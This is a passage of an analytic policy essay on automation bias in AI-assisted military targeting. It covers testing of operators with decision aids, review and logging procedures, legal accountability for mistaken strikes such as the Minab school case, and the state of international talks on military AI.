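*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score helped people match their trust to the model's reliability on each case, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. A low score is useful only if the reviewer knows, or can find out, something the model doesn't. The physicians whose diagnoses improved with traffic-light ratings and accuracy figures could reason through each case themselves.

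How the interface words uncertainty also matters. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. With the second, readers can see where the number comes from and are prompted to ask whether this case is like the others. For a target file, the equivalent would be "in tests, 90 of 100 buildings with this label were military". Most of the cost is in running those tests and repeating them when the model changes.

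### Explanations that raised misplaced trust

Explanations have a poor record as a remedy for blind trust in AI. Probasco and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as the people themselves. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. The later experiment by Palod and colleagues on language-model explanations provides less clear evidence of the same pattern.

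Kahn and colleagues add that explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designers have to avoid both faults, which is difficult because a busy officer may find the same explanation too simple for one file and too long for the next.

Assaad and Dorsey nevertheless want explainability designed into military systems from the start, and consider models that nobody can interrogate "ill-suited for military decision-making". They are right that investigators and lawyers need to trace how a system produced its output. A record for them can list the documents, instructions and model version. A persuasive paragraph for the approving officer serves a different purpose, and should be shown only if it raises the share of errors caught in a team test.

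### Changing how the staff work

A headquarters can require officers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation. The best evidence that this reduces automation bias is indirect. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Writing a reason takes perhaps a minute or two per file. But if a language model is on the same screen, the officer can ask it to write the reason, which then comes from the same source the procedure was meant to check. A better rule would require the officer to name one piece of evidence they have opened that supports the strike without relying on the aid's label.

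Officers should have to give a reason for accepting the software's advice at least as much as for rejecting it. If the interface requires a reason only for rejecting advice, accepting it becomes the easier choice.

A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Two people who each catch half of the errors together catch 75% if their mistakes are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same ones. Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same screen, were close to the second case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the US Navy has several qualified sailors identify each radar track on its Aegis ships, but one of those ships, the Vincennes, still shot down an airliner. The second reviewer should therefore start from the raw evidence and not know the first one's answer. That nearly doubles the staff time, so a headquarters might reserve it for targets with old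 records or civilians nearby.

Second reviewers usually see only what the first reviewer proposes to strike, so they don't catch omission errors, such as a launcher that the software failed to flag. American laboratories that screen cervical smears must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that a technician has found normal. A targeting staff could similarly re-examine a random sample of images in which the software found nothing.

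The same laboratory rules limit each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, and supervisors must set personal limits based on the technician's performance. Limits on target files would have a similar rationale. The evidence for them is again indirect, mainly the finding that AI advice influenced pathologists more under time pressure. Such limits would also slow review. At six files an hour each, 20 officers could review 120 files an hour and would need more than eight hours for 1,000.

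A limit on reviewers' workload won't hold if the software's output is unlimited. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly one every 0.6 seconds. Somebody has to decide how many of those solutions reach a person and how the software selects them, and tests of the operator and software together should include that selection.

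Training works best when it includes the aid's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during practice later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly. But this exposure didn't remove the risk of following wrong advice, and neither did the 20-hour course on language models that physicians in Pakistan took.

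Weaker forms of instruction seem to achieve less. After investigators concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot didn't keep drivers attentive enough, the company sent two million cars an update with more prominent alerts and an optional written summary. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that drivers could easily ignore the instructions and that the effect was still unclear when regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024. They also cite criticism that the Army's Patriot crews trained with "rote drills" when the job required judgement.

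Probasco and colleagues propose a qualification with classroom and practical parts, and suggest a rigorous examination for people who use decision aids in lethal decisions. They also want commanders to certify whole units, frequently if not continuously. Certifying units fits the evidence well, because a qualified analyst can still join a headquarters where nobody opens the source reports. The weak point is that training uses a collection of known failures, which takes months of use to build and becomes partly outdated whenever a supplier replaces the model.

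### Using more AI to check the first system

After the Minab strike, Central Command had Maven itself check the intelligence behind each target. A second program doesn't tire as a second human reviewer would, and it costs little once running. If the first system misses a date or misinterprets a report, a different model has a good chance of catching the error.

A second model that checks the first is much less likely to catch an error in the records than a misreading of them. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong recommendations, 60 because the model misread good records and 40 because the records are wrong. A checking model that catches 90% of the misreadings removes 54 errors and leaves 46. A third, equally good model removes five or six more. The 40 errors from bad records remain however many models read them. Since Maven can't correct those records, even an error that someone catches today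 may return in next month's file.

A checker is much more useful when it has evidence that the first system didn't use. For example, a program that compared each target with public sources might have caught the wrong label at Minab. An enemy can plant false information in public sources too, but when two sources conflict, the staff at least know where to look.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain an error, and the checker flags 8 of them along with 5% of the error-free files. Only 8 of its roughly 58 alarms are real. Staff who find that six in seven alarms are false will start to dismiss them, and will again miss errors that the checker was meant to help them catch.

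A file without an alarm can also mislead reviewers. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, argues that reviewers take the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system just can't detect the problem. Stein offers no measurements, but Skitka's students made this mistake, and some of Maven's users reportedly did too. The screen could reduce the risk by listing what the checker looked for and how often it misses each kind of error in tests. A message such as "No conflict found; misses 3 in 10 outdated records" would discourage reviewers from treating the check as final.

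An AI check that replaces human specialists also needs a different test from one that supports them. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the Pentagon has turned to AI after cutting its civilian-harm staff. Testers would have to compare the software with the specialists who left to justify that change, because almost any software would look good compared with no check at all.

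### What official guidance asks for

International texts mention automation bias but set no standard for measuring it. Kahn and colleagues quote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias as far as possible. A state could satisfy either text with brief training, such as a one-hour lecture. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision aids, while the UN draft concerns weapons.

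CSET's 2024 report is more specific about who should act. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita make a recommendation at each of three levels:

- Organisations should create and maintain qualification standards for users, and suppliers should explain clearly what their systems can and can't do.
- Designers should account for human factors and keep a system's design consistent from one version to the next. They should justify any departure to people who learned the old version.
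- Organisations should regularly review their policies and update them as the technology changes.

These are sensible, and the second applies directly to Maven, whose screens stayed much the same while the language model behind them changed. But the report sets no minimum catch rate. A targeting test also has to include time pressure, workload, stress and task difficulty, which the report leaves outside its scope, although it says that designers and trainers should consider them.

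Assaad and Dorsey want testing to continue throughout a system's life, including after software updates. They would set legal requirements during planning, build in auditability during design, and train operators in both the technology and their legal responsibilities before deployment.

American policy has recently put more weight on speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are written into law. The board could therefore presumably waive a Pentagon rule requiring team tests, but not an act of Congress requiring them.

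The presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeats the one-month target and also asks for assurance that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it doesn't say which office should provide that assurance or set aside money for the work. In May the Pentagon had already increased the number of approved suppliers of leading models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation will defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails. That is possible, but the experiments suggest that many operators would trust it too much.

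Thirty days is enough for some team testing, since eighteen officers in each group could complete the 33-hour version in a working week if the files were ready. Preparing realistic files with planted errors takes far longer, so a military would have to build them up in advance and keep them secret from suppliers, who might otherwise train their models on them.

### What armed forces have published

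The best-known public tests are the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which companies have about two weeks to build planning tools that military operators then use. In DASH 2, the software was about as accurate as people. The Air Force said that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These figures describe the algorithm alone, so they don't show how many of the invalid 30% an operator would have approved.

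Officers described the results differently. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the measured remarks of the officer who described the subtle errors with a colonel's statement, in a press release a few days earlier, that DASH 2 had proved that human-machine teaming "is no longer theoretical".

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution about the best software's wide lead over people in DASH 3. Most come from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. Everyone used unclassified substitutes for the real data. The company with the best score had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the background documents so that its software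 could read them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

According to the U.S. Air Force's account of DASH 3, operators' trust in the software rose steadily during the experiment. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. The account presents this as progress, which it may have been if she then found the other 20%. It doesn't include the numbers of bad plans the operators caught and passed, or the number of good ones they refused. Henley (2026), writing about the latest experiment in September, again emphasises how much faster the teams worked.

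The German trial of deepCOM comes closer to a team test with a language model because it had a comparison group, but nobody planted errors for the soldiers to catch. Armed forces may have run tests with planted errors in secret. The Air Force could run one publicly at little extra cost, since its DASH experiments already bring operators, software and invented problems into one room in Las Vegas.

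## Who answers when a supported decision goes wrong

Even a well-tested targeting cell will sometimes approve a strike on the wrong building. Four parties might then have to answer for it: the state whose forces attacked, the operator who accepted the software's advice, the commander who ordered the strike or ran the headquarters, and the company that supplied the software. Each answers under different rules, so clearing one doesn't clear the others.

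### The state

A state is responsible under international law if conduct that counts as its own breaks one of its obligations. In war, it is usually easy to show that the conduct was the state's own, because under a rule the United States accepted in the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. Software doesn't change this, so if an American officer approves a target that Maven proposed, the United States has chosen that target.

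It is harder to show that the state broke an obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law. But a state that didn't take feasible precautions has broken its duty, and nobody has to prove that a particular person had a guilty mind. Small failures can add up to a breach even if none would justify punishing anyone, for example when one office lets a record go stale, another skips a test and an analyst doesn't open an image.

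In October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for another building. Central Command's investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but hadn't committed a war crime, because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced a criminal trial.

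State responsibility is hard to enforce because an international court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

### The operator

A prosecutor who charges an operator with a war crime must prove the operator's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians or civilian buildings "intentionally". An operator who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks lacks that intent, even if the belief is careless.

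In its judgment against Galić, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I to include recklessness. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read the default standard in the court's statute as excluding recklessness, so an operator who acted recklessly might be guilty under the first test but not the second.

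Suppose four officers each approve a strike on the invented warehouse that had become a food store.

| What the officer knew | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|
| Read the summary and assumed that the image was recent | Negligent at most |
| Saw that the image was 14 months old, but sincerely trusted the software's high score | Probably negligent |
| Knew that the model often dropped dates and that many records were wrong, but didn't look | Arguably reckless |
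| Knew that the building was a food store with no military use | Intent |

Automation bias usually looks like one of the first two cases, so it will seldom amount to a war crime. A log that records only the approval would be the same for all four officers.

An American court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for neglect alone, which makes it tempting to punish whoever gave the final approval. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An officer who had two minutes and no access to the imagery shouldn't bear the main responsibility for missing what it showed.

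### The commander

A commander can be guilty directly, for ordering an attack, or indirectly, for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates.

Direct guilt becomes more plausible when the commander knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose tests show that one name in ten on a list doesn't belong to a militant. Each strike is 90% likely to be aimed at a militant, but if the errors are independent, there is only about a 0.5% chance that 50 strikes will all be aimed at militants. The commander can be practically certain that striking the people on the list will kill some who aren't militants, without knowing which strikes will do it.

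A prosecutor could argue that this certainty amounts to knowledge. The defence would reply that a court must judge each attack separately, and that each time the commander thought the target was probably lawful. Recklessness would be easier to prove than intent, especially if the commander had removed the checks that might have caught the errors.

Under the Rome Statute, commanders are indirectly responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and a program isn't a subordinate who can commit one. The Protocol is wider because it refers to a subordinate's "breach" and covers disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. A commander who knew that analysts were approving files without opening them,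 and did nothing, might therefore be responsible under the Protocol even if no analyst committed a crime.

Such a commander might argue that there was too little time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that a force can't excuse failing to take precautions by citing time pressure that its own choice to use AI created. This reading of the law is sensible but not settled.

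### The supplier

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. An executive could be complicit in a war crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone else committed the crime and that the executive at least knew of it. Proof that the executive sold a model that makes mistakes would fall far short of this.

Victims' families could sue the company for a defective product, but they would probably fail in an American court. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that American law doesn't allow such claims over combat.

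*Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, gives military contractors another defence if they followed a design the government had approved and warned it about dangers that they knew of and it did not. A supplier could lose this defence if it knew that its model dropped dates from summaries and did not tell the government, though the rule on combat might still protect it.

Human Rights Watch also points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say that companies should avoid contributing to abuses. It argues that companies should take more care than usual in war. The principles aren't binding, so in practice a supplier answers mostly to its customer, under the terms of their contract.

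### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons three years later. In outline:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine does.
3. It makes no sense to punish the machine.
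4. So a machine can cause deaths for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

The argument is weaker for a decision aid than for an autonomous weapon because a person can still stop the strike. It also assumes that responsibility requires more foresight than it does. A commander who fields a language model can't predict which summaries will be wrong, but knows that some will be. The commander can have testers measure how many and can decide what checks to require. The people who field, configure and approve the tool therefore remain answerable for those decisions.

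Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is probably true of the operator's accountability, but a commander who knowingly leaves the operator without control can be accountable for doing so.

This reply shows that somebody had a duty, but not that anybody committed a crime or that investigators could find out who failed. Human Rights Watch uses the term "accountability gap" largely for the difficulty of finding out who failed. It argues that opaque systems, supplied under classified contracts, make it much harder for victims to obtain a remedy. Dorsey and Bo similarly warn that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort both accountability and oversight.

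Even before language models, a targeting mistake could end with no one found guilty. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew should not be blamed, because they had been given the wrong target. It also advised against prosecuting senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims. A language model adds a supplier and its engineers to a chain of people that was already long enough to make responsibility hard to assign.

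The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a new category of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a crime. The idea would also suit decision aids. But it is hard to see why a family's compensation should depend on whether a program or a clerk mislabelled their building, so the argument supports paying the victims of all mistaken strikes.

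### Applying this to Minab

American missiles hit the Minab school, which American records had wrongly listed as a military target. The reports that some staff relied too much on Maven can't establish anyone's responsibility because they come from unnamed officials.

| Party | What the public evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its forces hit the school, and staff could have learned from public sources what the building was | An official account of the checks that staff made |
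| Operators | Someone accepted a false record | Who they were, what they saw and how long they had |
| Commander | Central Command ran the campaign | Whether commanders knew that this file was unchecked, or chose to skip the review of its intelligence |
| Palantir | It supplied Maven and denies that its software was at fault | What it told users about the software's limits |

The case against the state is the strongest. Nobody seriously doubts whose missiles they were, and the Pentagon would struggle to argue that looking up a fixed building on a public map was infeasible, because it takes so little time. But to convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor would need to show that the person knew the building was a school, or at least consciously ignored a serious risk that it was, and no public evidence shows either.

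Palantir's denial does nothing for the government's position. If the company is right that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data, the military was.

### Logs, investigations and error rates

A good log would contain most of the evidence missing from the Minab table. Campaigners and several governments want systems to be traceable, meaning that an investigator can reconstruct how a system reached a result. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a traceability requirement in their draft text on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Mexico told the expert group that traceability, predictability and explainability together provide a foundation for human control and accountability. Human Rights Watch also wants traceability for AI that helps people choose targets.

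A useful log for a targeting aid would record

- the model's version, its instructions and the documents it retrieved,
- the exact text and images on the officer's screen,
- which source files the officer opened, and for how long, and
- the decision, the reason for it and the time.

Storage is no obstacle. If the text for one target takes 100 kilobytes, 1,000 targets need about 100 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute or two of phone video. The log can refer to images the military already keeps.

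Secrecy is a more serious objection, since an enemy who stole the log would learn what misleads the software, but armed forces already store intelligence files that would do as much damage if stolen. Officers might also open every document for a few seconds just to look diligent. A headquarters could detect this by checking whether officers who open the documents also catch planted errors.

Logs are of little use unless someone is required to read them. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. The military would then be investigating itself, and only after someone suspected a violation. An officer who sees only an honest mistake may not suspect one.

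A better trigger for an investigation would need no legal judgement. For example, an investigation could be compulsory whenever a strike hits a school or hospital and staff had used AI on the target file. The military would then have to record which strikes involved AI. Its spokesperson told Airwars that it had no way of knowing this.

Civil aviation offers a way to make witnesses more candid. Its international rules separate accident investigations, which aim only to prevent future accidents, from proceedings about blame. A military that copied this separation would learn more about why an analyst trusted a summary. But it would need a second team, with its own evidence, to decide whether to punish anyone.

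Support for publishing error rates is less specific. Human Rights Watch calls for immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and its effects on civilians. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article, asks states in its statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm those functions cause. Neither group specifically asks for error rates.

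An overall error rate, along with the share of errors that reviewers caught, would let outsiders judge whether human approval provides much protection. A detailed breakdown could help an enemy, for instance by revealing that the software misses launchers under trees. Governments could publish the overall figures and show the breakdown to legislators or inspectors with security clearance.

### A named official who accepts the risk

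Two US military rules already require senior officials to accept certain risks personally, though neither was written with models that summarise target files in mind. The military's safety standard for equipment requires a designated authority to accept a known hazard before anyone is exposed to it. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve certain systems before development and again before fielding.

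The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, an American initiative, asks states to have senior officials oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications". It doesn't require anyone to sign a formal acceptance of the risk, though it comes closer to doing so than any other international document.

A signature would matter because it records what the official knew. An official who signs a form showing that reviewers missed four in ten outdated records during tests can't later claim to have believed that human review would catch them. The same form could protect an official who accepted a small risk for good reasons. A busy official may sign without reading closely, just as an officer may approve a target too readily. Requiring the official to write down the highest error rate they will accept, and the rate at which they will withdraw the tool, would at least make it harder to sign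 without reading the results.

### Banning AI output as the main basis for an attack

The campaign group Article 36 wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. It says those rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis for life and death decisions" and give people a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using any AI, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions, which states could lift once they had met conditions on data, human control and traceability.

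It is hard to decide when AI is the "basis" for a strike. A reviewer could delete everything the software produced from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence still justifies the strike. A target named by Lavender would fail this test if an analyst had confirmed only that the target was male. The Minab file might well have passed, because people had put the wrong label in the database years earlier. A ban of this kind would therefore guard better against deference to software than against bad records.

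Supporters of military AI object that a ban would also deny civilians the protection that better information could give them. The group Article 36 replies that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh the harm seen in real conflicts, where it sees more attacks and little human evaluation. Article 36 is right to ask for evidence of the benefits, but the evidence that AI has itself increased the harm is also thin, as the Somalia figures showed. A narrower ban could let software supply reasons against a strike, such as a report of families in a factory, while forbidding staff to rely on software as the main reason for a strike.

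### What states have agreed so far

The Political Declaration isn't binding. It calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but doesn't provide for access by victims or outside investigators. Human Rights Watch complains that such declarations use the term "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, led to informal talks on military AI in Geneva the following June. The talks covered decision aids but were exchanges of views, not negotiations.

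The most detailed text comes from the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft affirmed that people can't transfer responsibility to machines. It also called for understandable interfaces, measures against automation bias and a legal review of significant modifications.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition states agreed on, which describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A platform whose proposals need an officer's approval seems to fall outside that definition.

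Sari thinks the boundary is less clear. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The group's chair said the new wording means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network, the sensor or program that identifies a target may change from one attack to the next, so software could count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can send data to one. It might then need a legal review under Article 36. Sari adds that it is unclear whether states intended this.

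At a meeting the following week, France listed the practical implementation of accountability and the review of modified systems among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report weaker than the discussions behind it, but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

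Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a treaty on AI weapons, but states did not start negotiations. In October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cited as evidence of broad support for controls on these weapons. But the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 21 November that the review conference had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

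Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on the last night of the talks, the draft still said states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for such a treaty, but the account of the outcome matches the news report.

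### The case against new rules

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. At the September meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said that states face different security conditions. The United States was more open to further work. It wanted experts to spell out how existing rules apply and when a modified system needs another review, and it proposed that states voluntarily share their practices.

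These states have a good point about the duties. A commander must already verify targets, whatever software the staff use, so a new treaty that repeated this would add little. Their argument is much weaker on proving compliance. Existing law doesn't clearly require a military to record what the model showed, how often it was wrong or who accepted the risk, and without those records it is hard to tell whether anyone met the duties. If each state chooses its own form of control, one could also decide that a 20-second glance is enough.

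Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision aids: add them to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or make no special arrangement. They think any of the three could be justified and recommend that states consider a separate process. The November outcome makes the first option look unattractive, since those talks may not produce anything before 2028 and a single country can stop them. A separate process could focus on over-reliance and record-keeping, though the same governments would probably raise the same objections.

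A US defence bill would require human judgement when the military plans attacks with AI, but its rule on reporting incidents covers only fully autonomous weapons. If staff again approved a strike on a school because of an old record, that rule would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress.
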